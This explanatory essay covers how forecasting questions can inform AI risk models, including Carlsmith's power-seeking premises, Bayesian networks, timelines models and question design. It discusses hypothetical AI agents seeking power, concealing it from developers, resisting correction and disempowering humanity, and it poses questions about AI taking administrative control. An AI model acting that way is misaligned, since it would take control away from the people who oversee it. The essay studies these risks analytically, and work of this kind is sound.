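# Mapping forecasting questions onto the variables of AI risk models

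## What does it mean to forecast the variables of an AI risk model?

An AI risk model is an explicit account of how AI could cause some harm. It breaks a large claim, such as the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, into smaller quantities with causal or probabilistic links between them. These quantities are the model's variables, or parameters. One might be the probability that a safeguard fails, another the number of attacks that a criminal group attempts in a year. Nobody can look most of them up, and many are latent variables, meaning that people cannot observe them directly and have to infer them. Forecasters, however, work with events that anybody can check afterwards, such as a test score, an accident or a new law. Mapping forecasting questions onto a risk model means working out which checkable events provide evidence about which variables, and how the answers should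 change the model's estimates.

### Risk models

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm, the damage somebody suffers. Risk estimation then assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity. The idea is an old one in safety engineering. In 1981, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick described a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and its consequences.

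In these terms, a powerful AI system is a hazard. A high score on a test of hacking skill measures the hazard but not the harm, which also depends on who gets hold of the system, whom they attack and how well the targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at the test score.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the numerical side of the method to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of nuclear power plants. The study's engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities through a diagram. They used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from one mishap,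 such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward as each safety system works or fails.

Both kinds of tree assume that engineers can list the possible failures in advance, which is roughly true of a reactor. Developers of a general-purpose AI system cannot write such a list because the system operates in open-ended settings, and there is no long record of past catastrophes from which to estimate failure rates. AI risk modellers therefore rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people who know the field. Jackson and colleagues think they do so partly to compensate for tests that do not measure what the models need.

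### Forecasting questions and their scores

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a date and a written rule for deciding the answer, called its resolution criteria. The question resolves when someone applies the criteria and records the answer. Metaculus, a large public forecasting website, calls the criteria "the backbone of any forecasting question" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Elsewhere, Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor, ambiguous question, and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The score may not capture everything that worries people about collapse, but people who disagree about American politics will agree on the answer once the report comes out.

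Everyday predictions lack this property. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the context, and that a pundit whose predicted event doesn't happen can always reply that it nearly did or that it still will.

Scoring a probability forecast is simple once the outcome is recorded. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) devised a version of it for weather forecasts and explained its main advantage, which is that forecasters do best over many forecasts by stating the probabilities they believe.

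Scores of this kind made it possible to identify good forecasters. Between 2011 and 2013 the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which five research programmes competed to give the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, selected the top 2% of its forecasters each year and put them together in teams. It called them superforecasters, a word that now covers any generalist forecaster with an outstanding record of accuracy in such tournaments. Tetlock and colleagues report that the group showed no drift back towards the average from one year to the next, although some experts had put its results down to luck and expected them to worsen.

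Superforecasters can still be badly wrong about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question is little evidence of forecasters' skill, and the two groups were almost equally accurate over the questions resolved by then.

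The forecaster can now also be an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, although the human forecasts date from 2024. In the latest Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

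### Why nobody can wait for the ultimate question

The outcome that people most want to know about is usually far off. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the question about this outcome the ultimate question, and its example is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The question resolves "yes" if the world's population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100 and AI is a proximate cause. It is a well-formed forecasting question, but it is no use for finding out whose risk model to trust, because it can't resolve "no" until 2100 and would resolve "yes" only after almost everyone had died.

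Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make the same point about policy in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, arguing that the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act. Jackson and colleagues face the same problem when they ask how to validate an AI risk model. Flood modellers can check their predictions against flood records, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of building the model.

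Scoring forecasts of human extinction against a single outcome would teach us little about whose model was better, however long we waited. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction at 2%, another puts it at 20%, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.04. Both scores look excellent, even though the two forecasts would justify very different policies.

Forecasters with good short-run records have so far not tended towards either higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, so adopting their views does not settle disagreements about that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested for such a tendency once 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had resolved. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero.

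The remaining task is to choose near events that carry information about the far one. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with climate change. If the ultimate question is whether more than two billion people will die or be displaced because of it by 2100, then the average global temperature in 2040 is a useful thing to forecast. Knowing that temperature would not settle the question, but it would improve anyone's guess. An event or quantity used this way is called an indicator. Karger and colleagues warn that forecasts of near events help only if those events are precursors of the far one. This is much harder to establish for AI than for temperature.

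### A model with three variables

A small model shows what an indicator has to connect with. It describes one route to catastrophe, in three steps:

- **A**: by 2035, companies widely deploy AI agents that run long projects unsupervised. Probability 0.8.
- **M**: given A, some of these agents seek power in high-stakes ways that their developers did not intend. Probability 0.25.
- **F**: given A and M, attempts to correct the agents fail and catastrophe follows. Probability 0.10.

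The numbers are invented, not estimated, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The model's structure is a shortened version of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI.

The second and third numbers are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens, and P(M | A) is the usual notation for the probability of M given A. To get the probability that all three steps occur, one multiplies along the chain:

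P(A, M and F) = P(A) × P(M | A) × P(F | A, M) = 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.02

The same numbers fix the probability of every other way things could go, if M cannot happen without A, nor F without M.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No wide deployment | 1 − 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Deployment, no power-seeking | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Power-seeking, but correction works | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.90 | 0.18 |
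| Catastrophe | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.10 | 0.02 |

The "given" matters when asking a forecaster for a number. A forecaster who accepts the model and is asked simply whether AI agents will seek power in this way should answer 0.20, the sum of the last two rows. But the model's second variable is the probability given that companies deploy the agents, which is 0.25. A modeller who enters 0.20 instead discounts twice for the chance that companies never deploy them, and the total falls to 0.016. This error is easy to miss because 0.20 is a correct answer to the question the forecaster was asked.

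The 0.02 also covers only this route, and a full model of AI catastrophe would need to include others. Several of the 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper said that many real models work better as lower bounds on the risk than as estimates of it, because each covers only a fraction of the possible scenarios.

The three variables form a Bayesian network when drawn as a diagram with an arrow from A to M and another from M to F. Each variable has a probability table with one row for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. M's table has two rows (0.25 if A happens, 0 if it does not), and F's table also has two. *Conditional Trees* is named after a simplified kind of Bayesian network in which indicator questions lead up to one ultimate question. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees grasped the basics in about ten minutes.

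The diagram improves on a bare multiplication because it shows how news about any variable changes the probabilities of the others. If A turns out true, the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.02 to 0.025, and if A turns out false, the chance of catastrophe along this route drops to zero. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the forecaster's original estimate: 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.02.

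Observing an outcome can also change the probabilities of variables upstream of it. In this model, if the period covered ends without a catastrophe, that is weak evidence that the agents were safe. The probability that they were seeking power falls only from 0.20 to about 0.184 (0.18 divided by 0.98), because the model already assigned correction a 90% chance of working.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for AI because they can combine information from different kinds of sources and be updated with new evidence as conditions change. It predicts that the first ones will be small or medium-sized and answer fairly narrow questions. Larger networks are hard to build because a variable's probability table grows exponentially with the number of variables pointing to it. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs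 a table with 1,024 rows, and somebody has to supply a probability for each row.

A standard network also cannot contain loops. If an alarming case of M led companies to withdraw their agents, the network would need an arrow from M back to A, which would create a loop. Modellers can get round this by giving each variable a separate copy for every year, but the model then needs many more numbers.

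### Three tasks

Anyone who wants to use forecasts in a model like this has to choose which variable to ask about, write a question that tracks it, and then use the answer in the model.

Learning that M is true moves the chance of catastrophe to 0.10, while learning that A is true moves it only to 0.025, so M would give a forecaster the most information. But M is a latent variable that nobody can observe directly, and agents that seek power may have reasons to hide it. Wide deployment, by contrast, leaves traces in sales figures and company reports. This is a small example of the conflict that Karger and colleagues describe between questions that resolve cleanly and questions that matter.

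Writing the question means operationalising a vague idea or a model variable, which involves giving it resolution criteria. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions comes close to M. It resolves "yes" if, by 2050, AI developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour such as hacking or acquiring significant resources. That is far easier to check than M itself, but the answer can be wrong about M in both directions. Agents might seek power without anyone noticing, so that the question resolves "no" although M is true. The question might also resolve "yes" when M is false, because a developer spent the money on shutting down a system whose hacking never put much at stake.

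The answer to a forecasting question can change more than one variable in the risk model. If such an incident happens in 2030, a forecaster might raise P(M | A) from 0.25 to 0.40, but should not raise it to 1, because the incident does not prove M. This change alone raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.032. But the incident may also lead companies to deploy agents more slowly and monitor them more carefully. If P(A) drops to 0.7 and the probability that correction fails drops to 0.05, the probability of catastrophe becomes 0.014, which is lower than before the incident.

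## Which variables do AI risk models contain, and can people estimate them directly?

One way to get numbers for a risk model is to ask people for them. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022), Froolow looked for forecasts to analyse and found plenty of predictions of when advanced AI would arrive and of the overall chance of catastrophe, but hardly any of the steps in between that might lead to catastrophe, such as how long people could contain a dangerous system. The only model Froolow found with a number at every step was Joe Carlsmith's.

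### A chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a six-premise argument about what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion (advanced capabilities), make plans in pursuit of objectives (planning), and represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would do for them (strategic awareness). Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and Carlsmith gives each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

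1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. 65%.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. 80%.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. 40%.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%.
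5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. 40%.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. 95%.

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% but left the six probabilities unchanged, so readers can't tell which premise he had changed his mind about. He had never presented the original figure as stable. It ranged from about 1% with optimistic probabilities for the premises to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

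*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later built on the same chain by putting Carlsmith's premises into modelling software. It argues for entering probability distributions, which show how unsure the forecaster is about each number.

### A network of open questions

A chain can represent only one list of steps in one order. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project drew a network instead. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project aimed to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk, and how they bear on each other. The project extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the field's cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the risk.

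Some of MTAIR's variables describe what drives progress towards high-level machine intelligence, including computer hardware, neuroscience and racing between developers. Others describe how that progress unfolds, such as whether capabilities jump or rise gradually. They also include whether training produces "mesa-optimisers", systems that search for ways to achieve their own goals, which may differ from the goals their developers trained them on. A further group covers safety research and whether it works in time. The network's outcomes include several kinds of disaster, among them a takeover by one AI system or a coalition of them, and a gradual loss of control with no single moment when anyone seizes power.

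One path through the network starts with whether advanced AI will act as an agent, which affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors. Whether such redesign is feasible partly determines how fast capabilities could grow, and that affects the chance of catastrophe. An arrow in the network means only that information about one variable should change the estimate of another. The team can therefore include arguments by analogy. Human evolution, for instance, might be evidence about how AI will develop, even though it does not cause that development.

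The software can take probabilities, but the team spent most of its effort on the map, and by 2021 it had barely begun collecting numbers from experts as planned. The map is still useful to a forecaster because people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about which steps matter, as well as how probable those steps are. Jackson and colleagues observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes both disagreements only in prose, so they can't be used in calculations.

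### Models of timelines and takeoff

Another family of models covers AI progress but not the harm that might result. Timelines models estimate when AI will reach some level of capability, and takeoff models estimate how quickly it will improve after that. These estimates supply numbers for Carlsmith's timelines premise. They also affect how likely his later premises are, since faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct failures.

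The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how these models have developed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research. He split research into many tasks and asked how much more computing power developers would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them.

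The AI Futures Project bases its 2025 model on test results rather than estimates from the brain. The main trend in the model is the time horizon, which is the length of coding task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. The next is an AI that also matches the best human researchers at choosing research directions and experiments, an ability the group calls research taste. The last is superintelligence. The inputs include compute, human labour, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly research taste improves. The group says that only some of these values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

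Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in that model and built a version with eight, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) The whole model fits in two lines:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, the capability developers get from each unit of compute, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when f reaches one half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

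The second line links capability to automation. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the research tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and v sets how steeply automation rises with effective compute. Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and it is most sensitive to v and β.

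One parameter in the larger model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. This is Kwa's reason for simplifying the model, and it also bears on which variables are worth asking about.

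By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred an alternative starting point, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). A simple version needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 for the Automated Coder, and that its excess over 1 would double every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

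### What a forecaster can do with each variable

The variables in these models differ greatly in how far anyone can check a forecast of them.

| Kind of variable | Example | What a forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Directly observable | A leading AI company's annual revenue | Forecast it and compare with the published figure |
| Latent | Whether a deployed AI system would seek power if it had the chance | Forecast events that are evidence about it |
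| Conditional on something that may never happen | Whether AI disempowers humanity, given that its power-seeking has already done $1 trillion of damage | Give a conditional forecast, which nobody can score if the damage never occurs |
| Counterfactual | How fast AI companies' programmers would work without AI | Forecast the result of an experiment that compares people with and without it |
| Dependent on a disputed definition | When artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives | Choose a definition first, or give one forecast for each |

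Even observable quantities can be hard to estimate when data is scarce. The AI Futures Project had too little data to grade one of its own predictions, about the computing budget of the largest Chinese AI company. Latent variables, such as an AI system's objectives, are harder to estimate. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term objectives could behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk of getting caught.

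Coding uplift is a counterfactual variable because it compares a programmer's speed with the speed the same person would have had without AI. Experimenters can estimate the average by allowing AI on some tasks and not on others, but the estimates are far apart. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, employees at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in 13 months if the uplift is 4 and in 44 months if it is 1.04. Models of misuse, such as AI-assisted hacking, have the same difficulty because they require an estimate of how much damage attackers would do without AI.

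Definitions can change forecasts even more. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

Many variables belong in several rows of the table. For example, Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures is harder to turn into a forecasting question than it looks. It seems the easiest of his six because it names a sum of money, and he gives reference points such as Hurricane Katrina, at about $160 billion. But it counts only damage that AI systems cause by seeking power because of problems with their objectives, and forecasters can't learn an AI system's objectives from insurers' figures. It also assumes that the three premises before it are true.

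### Asking for the premises outright

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report assigned probabilities to his argument, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). The median was around 3%, close to Carlsmith's own 5%, but the estimates varied so widely that the median is not very informative.

The probabilities for the separate premises are more informative than the totals. Those given by Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, multiply to 44%, while those given by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, multiply to 0.4%, about 108 times lower. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5 of this gap (75% against 15%), disempowerment for 3.2, timelines for 2.6, and the other three premises together for another 2.6. Questions about the difficulty of alignment are therefore a better starting point for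 finding out which of them is closer to the truth than questions about the incentives to build these systems, on which they nearly agree.

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports a larger exercise. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament-winning Good Judgment Project, had superforecasters review the report. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the work. The superforecasters first made forecasts individually, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The figures below are medians of their final forecasts. The reviewers' column leaves out Soares, who merged several premises, and an anonymous reviewer who skipped one premise and may have misread another.

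| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ten reviewers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 10% to 90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% to 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to 65% |

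The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build dangerous systems (the top three rows multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him), but far less worried about what would follow (the next three rows multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him). They therefore disagree mostly about whether society would contain the failures, and a question about when AI will reach some capability would do little to settle that.

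Some of the gap comes from definitions and ethics rather than predictions about the future. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two different things. The group also put AGI by 2070 at 40% but APS systems by the same date at 80%. Carlsmith accepts that these estimates are compatible, since the thresholds differ, but wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify such different numbers. He also regards the catastrophe premise as largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record gives no obvious authority.

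He moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on distant questions, where their record is less proven. But he accepted that their lower numbers had to make him less confident in his view, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

### Does multiplying push the answer down?

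Some critics think the format makes the risk look smaller than it is. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and it can arise in two ways.

People dislike giving very high probabilities. Suppose the right figure for each of six premises is 95%, but a cautious forecaster writes 85%. Multiplying the six probabilities should give 74%, but the forecaster gets 38%. Splitting the argument into more premises would lower the forecaster's result further.

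The other is that people don't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In the three-step model from the previous section, agents seek power with probability 0.25 once companies deploy them widely (M), and correction then fails with probability 0.10 (F). Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, M has a probability of 0.7 and F a probability of 0.25. If it is easy, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. Averaging over the forecaster's present beliefs gives 0.25 for M and 0.10 for F, the same as in the model. But the model requires the probability of F given that M has happened, and M raises the chance that alignment is hard from 25% to 70%. The correct figure for F is therefore 0.19, which nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe, from 0.02 to 0.038.

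In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that the report is framed around how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when it could be framed around how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Soares similarly argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. The choice of framing can greatly change the estimate. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 12% chance of catastrophe, while one who gives 70% to each of six requirements for safety gets 88%.

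Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He agrees that his total is a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two to allow for that. But he argues that using fewer premises can also bias the estimate, by hiding how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many. He also reworked the argument with three premises, to which he assigned 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

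The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. This gap doesn't establish the bias, because medians can differ this way even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. For example, if three people give two premises 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%, the median for each premise is 10%, and the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Kokotajlo's answers are better evidence because they come from one person. His overall figure was 65%, while his premises imply 44%, though he may have been including routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

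The objection is right about the direction of these errors, but nobody has shown how large they are in practice. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to estimate either the premises or the total. This would show whether the format changes the answer, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

### Estimates that nobody can score

Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for prediction markets. "Much harder" has no resolution criteria, so two people who give a premise containing it probabilities of 40% and 75% may differ only in what they count as much harder.

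Even with perfect criteria, forecasts on the disempowerment premise probably could not be scored, because the premise is conditional on the first four, and Carlsmith's numbers imply only a 13.5% probability that all four come true. Timelines models are somewhat easier to test, because their milestones should arrive or fail to arrive within years, but past data are little help in testing them. METR notes that Kwa's model probably cannot be tested on the period before 2026, since the automation it describes had hardly begun before 2025.

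Without scores, readers can judge Thorstad's 0.00002% and Soares's 77% only by the arguments for each. The premises suggest where to look for events that could help decide between the two estimates. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures of the same sort, before any that cost $1 trillion, and gives this as one reason the high-impact premise might be false. Those smaller failures, and how companies and governments respond to them, could come early enough to score forecasts about them.

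## Why do the clearest questions often miss the risk?

A forecaster writing a question about Carlsmith's warning shots has to decide how precisely to define one. Asking whether any AI system will "seek power" by 2030 addresses the risk directly, but people will argue about the answer. It is easy to settle whether any AI failure has cost an insurer more than $10 million, but most failures of that size would have nothing to do with power-seeking. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance.

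### Small questions and large debates

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. A rigorous question has an answer that everyone will accept by a known date. It passes forecasters' clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. A relevant question bears on something policymakers care about, such as the stability of the Eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions. Tetlock said that nobody can enter such questions in a tournament. A tournament can include questions about Spanish bond yields, but he admitted that yields reveal little about whether the Eurozone will survive. In a later session, also published by Edge (2015), he said that questions which resolve rigorously "have to be micro".

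The trade-off comes partly from solving an earlier problem, which was that predictions were too vague. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, present tournaments as a cure because forecasters have to give numbers. But numbers can only be scored against definite events, and the events in the US intelligence tournament were narrow, while many important decisions rest on much more abstract considerations. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* gives the example of whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year, and says the tournament's questions resolved after about 100 days on average.

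Tetlock partly agreed with critics who compared forecasting tournaments to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp post because the light is better there. He said researchers had good ways to measure the accuracy of a forecast but not the quality of a question, so tournaments rewarded only accuracy. People who test AI forecasters need thousands of questions, so they are similarly tempted to choose ones that are easy to produce. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier attempts to automate question-writing relied on regularly published data such as weather and stock prices, which made the questions less varied and less useful.

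Forecasting experts also find it hard to choose good indicators for AI. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), Tetlock suggested looking for signs that AI was advancing fast enough to disrupt labour markets. His examples were AlphaGo's recent victory at the board game Go, and driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. AlphaGo's victory was undisputed but had little direct connection to jobs, since very few people play Go for a living. Driverless Ubers are more closely connected to jobs but harder to define. By the end of 2017, Ubers in Pittsburgh were driving passengers with an employee behind the wheel ready to take over, so whether they counted as driverless depended on the definition.

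### Reliable questions that measure the wrong thing

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with tests. They cannot observe intelligence or depression directly, so they infer them from people's answers. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct rather than something else. A latent variable in a risk model is also a construct, and a forecasting question is a single-item test of it.

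Reliability, unlike validity, is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. Good resolution criteria make a question reliable, but they can't make it valid, just as a tape measure gives everyone the same reading but can't measure intelligence.

Karger and colleagues warn that "face validity is not enough", meaning that a question can look connected to a long-run risk without being informative about it. What a question is taken to measure can also shift easily, as it does in their own diagram of questions leading to an AI catastrophe. The diagram begins with whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems. It labels this outcome as AI being strong at software engineering, while the accompanying text describes the question as being about tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A forecast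 of the APPS score covers only how well AI will solve set programming problems, which is different from doing a software engineer's job or having fluid intelligence.

The usual way to check validity is to measure the same construct by several methods and see whether the results agree. Karger and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologists Campbell and Fiske in 1959 and complain that designers of forecasting tournaments have neglected it. For AI risk, it would mean asking several questions about each variable, which is one reason to write questions in clusters.

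### False yeses, false noes and disputes

A question can fail to measure its variable in three ways. It can resolve "yes" when the variable has not changed (a false yes), it can resolve "no" when the variable has changed (a false no), or the judges may be unable to agree on the answer.

Tetlock describes a forecasting tournament question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He reports that they did find evidence of it. This didn't show that Israel had killed Arafat, since the polonium could have got there in other ways, which the best superforecasters worked through. But some people with strong views treated the question as an accusation against Israel and answered "no" to that instead. Forecasts on a clear question can therefore be wrong because forecasters answer the larger question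 behind it.

Questions about AI announcements carry a similar risk, because claims are easy to find but are poor evidence of what a system can do. One Metaculus question asked whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. If the Metaculus question had covered 2026, Brockman's remark might have resolved it "yes" without adding any evidence about Astra's abilities. Judges would also have had to decide whether a president's personal opinion counts as a claim by the lab.

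Strict criteria are the usual protection against a false yes, but they make a false no more likely. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a well-known example. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains, it requires an AI system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human, of a type that would win a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
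- a score of at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of the world
- a score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*

A single system has to do all this, so nobody can qualify by combining four specialised programs. Each condition closes a loophole, but a system that could do most office jobs might still fail to resolve the question because nobody had tried it on the Atari game. On the play-money prediction site Manifold, a trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. In August 2025, about 1,700 Metaculus forecasters had a combined estimate of November 2027. That date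 reflects their views on both AI progress and whether anyone will run the tests.

Metaculus's harder version of the question, about the first "general" AI system, had an estimate of June 2033 at the time. Even that version may be too easy to satisfy. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI.

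A fixed threshold can have the same effect as a strict list of tests. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions is about AI systems taking administrative control away from people. One event that would resolve it "yes" is AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. An AI freeze on half the country's bank accounts for eleven months would not meet that condition, although it would surely change most people's view of the risk.

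Disputes can arise even when everyone agrees on the facts. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI systems in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so they have to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A harness adapted to OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

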